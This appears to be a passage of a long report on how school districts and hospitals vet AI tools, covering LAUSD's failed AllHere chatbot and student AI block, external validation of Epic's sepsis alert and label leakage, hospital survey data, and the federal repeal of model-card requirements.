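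A more useful question for AllHere's references was whether the company had ever done comparable work. Ed had to draw records from many separate systems, which the education technology analyst Michael Feldstein calls the "well-known hard part of edtech" in EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024). Feldstein saw no evidence that the company had done this before, and guessed that the job as announced could cost ten times what the district was paying. The district could have found this out before it signed, without uncovering any fraud, so I would put this check ahead of the financial one.

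Paying in stages limits a buyer's loss if a vendor fails, though it doesn't help predict the failure. Los Angeles had paid about half the price when AllHere failed, while Miami-Dade had paid about $1.6 million of $1.8 million and held back only the last instalment, according to GovTech's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy*. The condition for each payment matters most. In Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino's *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (2026), Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology, recommends testing any tool with a small group of its real users first. If the larger payments had depended on such a trial, a few dozen families would have encountered "Ask your teacher" well before the launch party.

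Keierleber (2024) reported in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* that the district owned the chatbot and would have earned a 2% royalty on sales to other districts. The portal survived, but the moderators worked for AllHere, so the district could not safely run the chatbot it owned. A contract can require a vendor to train the buyer's staff, but the vendor has to do so while it is still solvent and has employees to do the training.

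None of these four checks would have revealed the data practices Whiteley describes. The contract already had rules on student data, but a vendor can agree to such rules and then break them. Someone would have had to inspect the prompts Ed was sending, which takes technical staff and access to the system. Whiteley asked how smaller districts could manage such audits if the second-largest district could not. Even without an audit, the district could have replied to his emails, which he says nobody did until the press took an interest.

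### The block on student AI

Los Angeles had restricted AI before. According to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the district banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and by the following August Carvalho was considering looser rules. The later policy let students aged 13 and over use approved generative AI tools after they took a lesson in "digital citizenship" and reviewed the district's rules on responsible use.

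By 2026 the school board was moving away from classroom technology. In April, after more than a year of campaigning by parents, it voted unanimously to limit classroom screen time. It also set up a committee to recommend an AI policy. At the committee's first meeting, on September 2, staff announced that the district had already blocked generative AI for students. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that this surprised the board members in the room, including the committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, though she largely agreed with the block. Parents who had come to ask for a moratorium changed their speeches at the podium to say thank you.

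Staff had acted before the elected members could deliberate, though the committee still has until the end of the school year to propose something permanent. Boards can also be unaware that their district is buying AI. In 2024, after San Diego's school district bought a tool that suggests grades for students' writing, two board members said they had not known the district had signed a contract involving AI.

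The Los Angeles block covers an estimated 378,000 students in every grade for the 2026–27 school year, whereas New York's moratorium stops at eighth grade. The district enforces the block mainly through a web filter called Lightspeed, which blocks any website or app categorized as an AI tool on district Chromebooks. A similar program covers tablets. The block also applies on a personal laptop when a student is signed in to a district profile, but not after the student signs out or switches to a phone. The district has no mechanism or policy to stop students from doing schoolwork with AI on their own devices.

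The filter also records how long students use each app, "to the second" according to the district's interim chief information officer. That could give Los Angeles much better data on software use than New York has, but only for activity on district devices. If students move their AI use to their phones, the records will show a drop even though total use hasn't fallen.

### AI inside approved software

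A filter of this kind works best when AI has its own website or app. AI features embedded in software that students already use and may need are harder to filter. Klein (2026) gives several examples in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

Google Search now puts an AI-generated summary above its results by default, so students see it without asking for AI. Blocking the whole search engine to avoid the summaries would do far more harm than good. Los Angeles told students not to interact with them. Klein points out that students can hardly "unsee" an answer at the top of the page, and the websites below it may also contain AI-written text, labeled or not.

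Design tools such as Canva and PowerPoint use generative AI to suggest images and layouts, so a student making slides may use it without opening a chatbot. Whether a district can turn off these features and keep the rest of the tool depends largely on whether the vendor offers a setting to do so.

Translation and text-to-speech tools pose a different problem, because the AI may be the part of the software a student needs. A child who has just arrived from Guatemala may rely on a translation app to follow a science lesson, and another may need a program to read the textbook aloud. Some of these tools now run on generative AI, and a ban on the technology would take them away. A district therefore has to make exceptions by purpose, as New York did, and decide which uses qualify.

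Vendors can add such features without a new purchase. To keep up, a district would have to review updates as well as products, or get a contract that requires the vendor to leave new AI features off until the district turns them on.

### What a partial ban can achieve

Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford University, doubts that a district can simply switch off generative AI. Even the predictive text in an email program may now use it. Lee thinks districts that announce a ban probably mean they are turning off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems, and he expects odd cases that the districts did not foresee.

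Kelly Clancy, the New York parent campaigner, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that AI is everywhere, so schools should not try to ban it. Clancy argues restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University agrees districts can turn off the most troubling features, and hopes a moratorium will give people time to work out what a safe product for schools would look like. But Jones would rather schools or communities decide than a huge district set one rule for everyone.

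Lee and Clancy can both be right, since a ban with gaps may still cost a vendor money. There is some evidence that vendors respond to pressure. In January 2026 MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools, removed a chatbot called Raina from all its student products, amid concerns that children might form unhealthy attachments to it. Baires (2026) reports in *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* that parents in Bend, Oregon, had objected to Raina, while school leaders there defended it. MagicSchool made the change without any district having to ban the chatbot, though one case cannot show how often that happens.

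MagicSchool depends on schools for its business, which gives them leverage. Google's search engine has so many users outside schools that losing students in Los Angeles would barely reduce its audience. A partial ban is therefore likely to change products made for classrooms more than the general-purpose software where embedded AI is hardest to avoid. But Google also sells to schools, and large districts could jointly refuse to buy its other products unless it adds an off switch for search summaries.

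## A sepsis alert tested by the hospital that used it

New York and Los Angeles had little evidence of how well AI tools worked for their own students. A hospital is better placed to find out, because its records include both a program's predictions and what then happened to the patients. The University of Michigan's hospitals used such records to test a sepsis alert that hundreds of American hospitals had switched on, and found it much less accurate than the vendor's figures suggested.

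### An alert inside the records software

In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Antibiotics and fluids help most when patients get them early, but sepsis is hard to recognise at that stage. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards, but often not while it is developing.

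Epic Systems sells electronic health records software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Its Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other data to produce a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. The first version used logistic regression, which weights each piece of data and combines the results into a single score. Epic developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

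The model came with Epic's records software, so a hospital could start using it without finding a new vendor. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model by 2021. Nobody outside Epic had to test it first. MedCity News (2021) noted that hospitals often use such algorithms with little regulatory review. Even makers that need clearance to sell decision-support software as a medical device usually have to show only that the product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one.

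### Michigan's test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays. The stays involved 27,697 adults admitted to Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers combined the criteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to track sepsis with a second definition, which required a diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one sign of a failing organ, all within six hours. By this combined definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 6.6%.

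The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's documents reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

The AUC describes how well a model ranks patients, whatever threshold a hospital sets. To count alerts, the researchers needed a threshold, and they used the one Michigan had already chosen, a score of 6. Epic recommended something between 5 and 8. At 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic ones. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, the results look like this:

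| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Four standard measures of accuracy come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of septic patients who trigger an alert: 22 of 66, or 33%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert: 775 of 934, or 83%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis: 22 of 181, or 12%.
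- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it: 775 of 819, or 95%.

Because 93% of all the patients had no sepsis, a hospital could nearly match the last figure by assuming that nobody had it. Flagging 181 patients at random would have caught about 12 of the 66 who had sepsis, ten fewer than the model caught.

Clinicians had also spotted most of those 22 patients themselves. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked who had received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Only 183 of the septic patients the model flagged, about 5 per 1,000 stays, had not received them by then. Staff would therefore have had to assess 181 patients to find 5 whose treatment the alert might have sped up. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the Covid-19 pandemic,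 after nurses complained that there were too many.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had identified septic patients from billing codes, and hospitals and departments differ in how they bill. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when.

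The third reason is the data the model uses. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at nine o'clock and orders antibiotics. The model treats antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so the patient's score rises at a quarter past nine. At ten the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The model appears to have predicted sepsis 45 minutes early, but the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data used to predict it.

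Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which are common first steps in treating or diagnosing sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, one of these orders came before the patient met the definition. In the headline of *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the University of Michigan said the model may be "cribbing doctors' suspicions".

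Part of that drop occurs simply because any model has less data to work with early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though Epic's fell further. A lactate test is also imperfect evidence that a doctor suspected sepsis, since American quality rules encourage hospitals to test early.

### Epic's reply and the second version

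Epic answered that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. It said Michigan's threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team trying to catch as many cases as possible, while a higher one would give ward staff fewer false alarms. It also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula and its accuracy figures. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, a spokesperson pointed to the same 183 patients, saying the model would probably have identified them and that they "otherwise might have been missed".

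The point about the 183 patients is fair, because sepsis is often fatal and that number is not trivial for one health system in under a year. The point about the threshold is weaker. The model already missed more than two-thirds of cases, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more. It also could not have changed the AUC. If hospitals have to tune the model before they can trust it, they also have a reason to test it locally.

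Epic released a second version in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that Epic started work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so publication cannot have prompted the redesign. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, although it did exist when Epic released that model in 2018. The new version also replaces the weighted formula with a large set of decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Epic now recommended this retraining before clinical use, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

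The new version works much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems that had retrained the model. The old version ran in the background, and the new one outperformed it at every site. The AUC fell by no more than 0.03 when the researchers measured against the moment clinicians first acted, so the new version depends far less on clinicians' actions. Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, roughly in line with the study's results.

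| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds vary too much for one hospital to copy another's. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch well under 60% of its cases. Even at a hospital's own threshold, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. These figures leave out patients who became septic in their first hour, before a blood count came back, because Epic considers the scores unreliable until then. They made up 30% of septic cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of cases there.

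Two further studies from 2026 show how much the measured accuracy depends on the method. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. The number of patients counted as septic ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. When they excluded scores that came after a lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so the new version may still rely partly on clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

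Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the sepsis model without retraining at the three Tufts hospitals, also in the Boston area. Most studies judge a whole stay by its highest score, and by that measure the AUC was 0.86. The researchers then checked each hour whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly test is closer to what nurses experience, since they have to decide about each alert without knowing how the stay will end.

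### A tool that appeared to save lives

An accurate model helps patients only if staff act on its alerts, and few sepsis studies have checked whether patients do better. Researchers at the University of California San Diego did check, for a model they built themselves called COMPOSER. It predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead. To reduce false alarms, they designed it to mark unfamiliar cases as "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*).

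The San Diego hospital turned on the sepsis alert in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the two years before with 1,152 from the five months after. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alert, based on past trends, the season and how ill the patients were. The difference of 1.9 percentage points amounts to about 22 fewer deaths than predicted. Staff also completed the recommended steps of sepsis treatment for 53% of patients, compared with a predicted 48%.

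The evidence that the alert saved lives is weaker than it looks. The death rate fell only 0.8 points, from 10.3% before the alert, and the rest of the benefit depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The researchers did not assign patients to the alert at random, and both departments used it, so there was no comparison group from the same months. They found a significant fall in deaths at only one of the two hospitals. They also did not check whether false alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics. However, patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses responded to an alert by telling a doctor, which is how one would expect such a tool to help.

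Earlier work suggested that about four in five of COMPOSER's alerts would be false. But there were fewer than two per nurse per month, and nurses chose to notify a doctor about more than half of them. This may explain why even Epic's first version seems to have helped at one centre. In a small randomised trial there, which Boussina and colleagues mention, patients treated with the help of Epic's score spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks. Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed a study from MetroHealth in Cleveland that also found benefits in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Healthcare IT News).

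### What a local test takes

Another hospital could combine the methods of these studies into a procedure like this:

1. Choose a definition of sepsis, write database queries that find the patients who meet it, and check some of the records by hand. The Mass General Brigham team reviewed 35.
2. Run the model in silent mode, which means storing its scores without showing them to staff. Otherwise the alerts may change who gets antibiotics, and several definitions of sepsis depend on antibiotics.
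3. Leave out scores from after treatment began, and see whether the accuracy holds up.
4. Count true and false alerts at several thresholds, and choose one that gives staff a workload they can manage.
5. Compare the results across wards and groups of patients.
6. Repeat the test after switching the alert on. San Diego does this every two weeks.

A basic test does not need a huge amount of data. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 septic patients between them in less than six months. That would be enough to estimate sensitivity to within about ten percentage points, so a small hospital could tell an alert that catches a third of cases from one that catches two-thirds, but it could not reliably compare how well the alert works for different groups of patients. Retraining the alert takes far more data; Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters.

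For many hospitals, staffing is the harder part of such a test. Someone has to extract the scores, reconstruct when each patient became septic and understand pitfalls such as label leakage. At Michigan, clinical analysts and engineers checked by hand that the system was recording treatment orders correctly, and Kamran and colleagues had funding from Cisco Research and the National Science Foundation. San Diego spent two to three years building support for COMPOSER, then six months preparing staff and the alert, including a silent trial in which doctors reviewed the model's output. An editorial published with the first Michigan study, and quoted by Fierce Healthcare, argued that health systems should pay for data scientists to evaluate models, just as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients.

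These tests are also slow. Michigan's data ended in October 2019, but the study came out in June 2021, three years after Epic released the model. The four-system study of the second version appeared three and a half years after that version's release. A hospital can act on its own results sooner, but others usually have to wait for publication.

A hospital elsewhere could still reasonably doubt that Michigan's result applied to it. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the first version did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. A large academic centre like Michigan has many such patients, but other kinds of hospital could not assume that the model would do better for them. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and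 colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 15% in two county emergency departments in Texas, and half of the correct alerts came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

No one had to act on the Michigan study, either. It was a journal article without the force of a recall, so each hospital had to decide for itself whether to switch off an alert that came with its records software. Some did, according to STAT. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the study. Michigan used it for live alerts until it switched to the second version in November 2024. A likely reason is that international guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, so a hospital that turned off a poor alert still needed another way to screen.

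## American hospitals: who tests AI, with what information

The University of Michigan had researchers who could examine a sepsis alert closely, but many hospitals have no such researchers. National surveys, which rely on hospitals' own reports, give a rough idea of how many hospitals test their models at all.

### What hospitals report

The fullest figures come from a federally funded yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses its questions on predictive AI, meaning models that sort patients or give them risk scores, for example for sepsis or for missing an appointment. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records, up from 66% the year before. About nine in ten of those used it to predict what would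 happen to inpatients. Use grew fastest in office work, where the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year.

The survey also asked the hospitals that used such models whether they had evaluated them.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
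| Most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least a few models after putting them to use | not asked | 79% |
| Most or all models after putting them to use | not asked | 58% |

A hospital that uses twenty models and has tested two of them counts as having evaluated "at least a few". That loose measure barely changed between the two years, but more hospitals tested most of the models they used in the second year.

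An article by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* (2025), based on the same survey, gives lower figures for 2023, with 61% of hospitals evaluating their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures nearly match the share of hospitals that tested most or all of their models, so the article probably counted only those hospitals and handled incomplete answers a little differently. If so, its figures should be compared with the 2024 figures of 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, not 82% and 74%.

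Even the lower figures may overstate how many hospitals test their AI. Only 51% of hospitals answered in 2024, down from 58%. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences such as size, ownership and region, but weighting cannot correct for hospitals that replied because they were proud of their work on AI. One person answered for each hospital, typically the chief information officer. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it tested them for bias. These "don't know" answers seem to be counted in the total, in which case only about 3% of hospitals said outright that they had tested no models for accuracy. A "don't know" from the head of IT may mean that another department does the testing or that nobody does.

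"Evaluated" can also refer to very different tests. Michigan's old sepsis alert looked accurate when researchers counted every score, but not when they excluded scores recorded after clinicians had acted. A hospital that ran only the first test could truthfully report that it had checked the alert's accuracy, but it would have wrongly concluded that the alert was accurate.

### Independent hospitals

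In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Nearly all hospitals with more than 400 beds used it, compared with 59% of those with fewer than 100. Among rural hospitals, 56% used it.

A hospital without predictive AI has no model to test, so low use is not a failure of oversight. But Chang and colleagues also found that, among hospitals with AI, those in larger systems were more likely to test it on local data. One likely reason is that a system can employ one team to test models for all its hospitals. This makes the national figures harder to interpret, because a dozen hospitals could answer "yes" based on a single study by a central office, even if each hospital's own patients made up little of the data.

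Of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% had models from the company that sells their records software, 52% had models from other companies and 50% had built some themselves. Among customers of the records vendor with the largest market share, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other vendors' customers. A records vendor's models are convenient because they already have access to the data and the vendor maintains them, but they leave the hospital with little leverage. It can switch off a poor model, but it is unlikely to replace its whole records system just because the vendor won't explain how the model works.

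### What the model card showed

For a short time the federal government required records vendors to explain their models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies records software that meets a list of criteria. Vendors do not have to take part, but hospitals rely on certified software to participate in some Medicare programmes, and nearly all ordinary hospitals use it. A rule known as HTI-1 added model cards to the criteria for predictive tools. From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to supply 31 pieces of information about it, called source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, they covered:

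- who developed the model and who paid for it
- its purpose, the patients it was for, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer had validated it, and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

Developers also had to manage the risks of these models and publish a description of how they did so.

The cards were not public. Healthcare Dive reported that the rule required access for "a limited set of identified users", which did not have to include every nurse. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, adds that these users had to be able to write and revise the cards. They also had to be able to give feedback on a tool. The hospital had to be able to export and analyse that feedback, along with the date, the place and what the user had done. ONC (2024) explained in its guidance that a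 developer was not responsible for the accuracy of anything a hospital had changed.

In principle, then, a hospital could have added its own test results to the vendor's. If the rule had existed when Michigan ran its study, staff could have put their own accuracy figure on the card beside Epic's higher one. A reader who saw antibiotic orders listed on a good card among the sepsis model's inputs might also have suspected label leakage before anyone ran a test. But Michigan could not have learned from any card how the model would perform on its own patients.

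### Why the government removed it

In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed to abolish it. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. It removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged, according to trade reports including *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). Vendors no longer have to display source attributes or update them. The rule also ends federal certification audits of how vendors manage risk and monitor models for declining accuracy, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). It takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by GAO, the government's audit office.

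The opening pages of ONC's rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) justify the cuts in general terms. They argue that developers relieved of "burdensome and unnecessary requirements" will have more time for what hospitals and doctors need, and that cheaper certification will bring more competitors into the market and give buyers more choice.

ONC gave more specific reasons for abolishing model cards in its proposal, four of which the California Department of Justice (2026) lists in a letter of objection signed by Attorney General Rob Bonta. ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the cards, that the expected benefits had not appeared, that technology companies outside the certification programme did not have to produce them, and that removing them would encourage innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC added with the final rule that the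 safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

ONC's best evidence was its statement that it knew of no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or edited a source attribute. This is striking, because vendors had paid to meet the requirement. But the cards had existed for less than a year, and hospitals had no particular reason to publish how often staff looked at them. Research on whether the cards improved hospitals' decisions was unlikely to have been finished by then.

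The cards' defenders also had little evidence that hospitals used them. The California Department of Justice cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were CHAI members, and people can value transparency without reading a card. CHAI has also tried its own model card in 36 health systems, which is better evidence that some hospitals will make an effort to use one.

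A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some said ONC had looked for the wrong readers. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study a model's training data, but the hospital's purchasing, safety and AI committees do that work before the doctor sees an alert. This is a good reply to the complaint that clinicians ignored the cards, because a document that five people read before a purchase can affect thousands of patients.

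The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. A hospital that bought a model from a start-up with no certified product was not entitled to a card, so the rule burdened some vendors but not their competitors. California called it a "lowest common denominator" argument. Even so, the rule covered the largest single source of models, since four in five hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of their models from their records vendor.

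The government expects HTI-5 to save $108 million a year, which it values at $1.55 billion in total, but these savings come from the whole rule, not just the model card provisions. EHR Association (2026), which represents the records vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but it did not mention model cards.

### The duty that remains

ONC's suggestion that other rules would protect patients is the weakest part of its case. Many of the decision-support tools in records software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For those tools, the main federal protection left is the anti-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar factors as inputs. Hospitals can do this far more easily if vendors disclose the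 inputs. The California Department of Justice therefore argues that the repeal shifts a burden to hospitals instead of removing it.

The letter also gives an example of how a model can discriminate without using race. In 2019, researchers examined a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, and the program underestimated their needs. A reviewer could have spotted this by asking what the program predicted.

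Bonta's office began asking California hospitals about such tools in 2022. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that much of the relevant information was proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias or made it worse. These replies, which came before model cards were required, suggest how hospitals behave when vendors can decide what to disclose. The letter does not give the number of hospitals behind each answer.

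ONC listened to a similar argument about privacy and security. It had also proposed removing all 13 of those criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that welcomed the final rule, reports hospitals' warnings that they would have to verify the features themselves and that small and rural providers had the least power to get them written into contracts. Gayed defends treating AI differently on the grounds that buyers cannot easily verify security, while the market can settle how a vendor explains its model. But buyers can't easily verify a model's training data either, and rural hospitals have no more bargaining power over AI than over encryption.

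In June 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported that health organisations wanted more support from the Department of Health and Human Services for AI governance and help evaluating tools. Four months later, the department stopped requiring the documents that an evaluation would start from.

### What to put in the contract

Some vendors may keep their model cards anyway. When ONC proposed removing other criteria, such as the one for lists of implanted devices, it argued that vendors would not bother to strip out features that customers already used (Federal Register, 2025). That is plausible for the screen that displays a card, but less so for the card's contents, because each new model needs a new card and each update may make an old one wrong.

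Hospitals that want the information should therefore ask for it in writing. Nonalgorithmic recommends putting all 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update to a model. Michigan's experience suggests that the agreement should also require the vendor to let the hospital test a model in silent mode before using it. The vendor should also have to disclose which clinical orders the model uses as inputs, so that the hospital can test for label leakage.

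The contract also needs a remedy. A promise to supply a card is of limited use if the vendor can supply an empty one, and HTI-5's critics should admit that the old rule allowed this too. Vendors also sometimes exaggerate. In 2024, Texas settled with a developer of medical AI that the state's Attorney General had accused of making false claims to hospitals about its products. The contract could let a hospital switch a model off without penalty and recover part of the price if the documents turn out to be wrong. A model bundled with the records system may have no separate price, so the right to switch it off may be all the hospital can get.

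Large hospital systems can negotiate such terms and have staff who can interpret the information they receive. An independent hospital could ask for the same terms as a larger neighbour, or buy jointly with other hospitals. Otherwise it is likely to depend on the information the vendor gives every customer.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff override a model. Medicare's pilot of AI in prior authorisation, the approval a treatment needs before the insurer will pay, shows why these records are useful. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. So the reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Calculating this requires records of both decisions, because the official approval rate alone doesn't show how many approvals came from the reviewers.

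### Certifying a hospital instead of a product

Private organisations have begun to set standards of their own. The Joint Commission, a non-profit body that accredits most American hospitals, introduced a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026. It followed guidance that the Joint Commission and CHAI had issued together in September 2025. The guidance asks a hospital to have:

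- policies and people responsible for AI
- protection for patients' privacy, and openness with them about its use
- security for data and limits on how others may use it
- continuing checks on the quality of its tools
- a way to report safety incidents confidentially to an outside body
- a process for assessing risk and bias
- training for staff.

CHAI's governance playbooks are meant to turn these headings into procedures, such as ones for deciding who reviews a new tool and what would make the hospital withdraw it.

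All seven concern the hospital, so a hospital could meet them and still run a poor sepsis model, at least until its own checks revealed the problem. In 2019 a well-organised committee that trusted Epic's figures might have approved the alert in good faith.

Certifying each model would not solve this either, because a model's performance varies between hospitals, as it did even for the updated sepsis alert. A certificate could establish that the developer had tested the model honestly, but each hospital would still need to choose its own threshold and check the results. Certifying models and certifying hospitals are therefore complementary. The Joint Commission can ask whether a hospital has a process for testing models, and a model card helps the hospital's staff ask the right questions when they test one. HTI-5 removes the federal guarantee that hospitals will have the card, at the same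 time as the Joint Commission's certification is being introduced.

The certification is voluntary, so the first applicants are likely to be hospitals that already have AI committees and staff to prepare the paperwork. Hospitals can treat Medicare patients without it, so those that need the most help have the least reason to pay for an assessment. The certification could still be useful to them if they can use the playbooks instead of inventing a procedure.

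### One tool and one committee

*Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes in some detail how Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, decides whether to adopt an AI model. FURM stands for "fair, useful and reliable models." One of the tools the paper covers looks for patients who may have undiagnosed peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs.

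The reviewers first ask what problem the tool would solve, who would benefit and what the hospital does now. The case for the artery model is that many people have the disease without knowing it, and that treatment can prevent serious complications. Reviewers also ask the people involved about ethical concerns, such as whether the model would miss some groups of patients more often than others.

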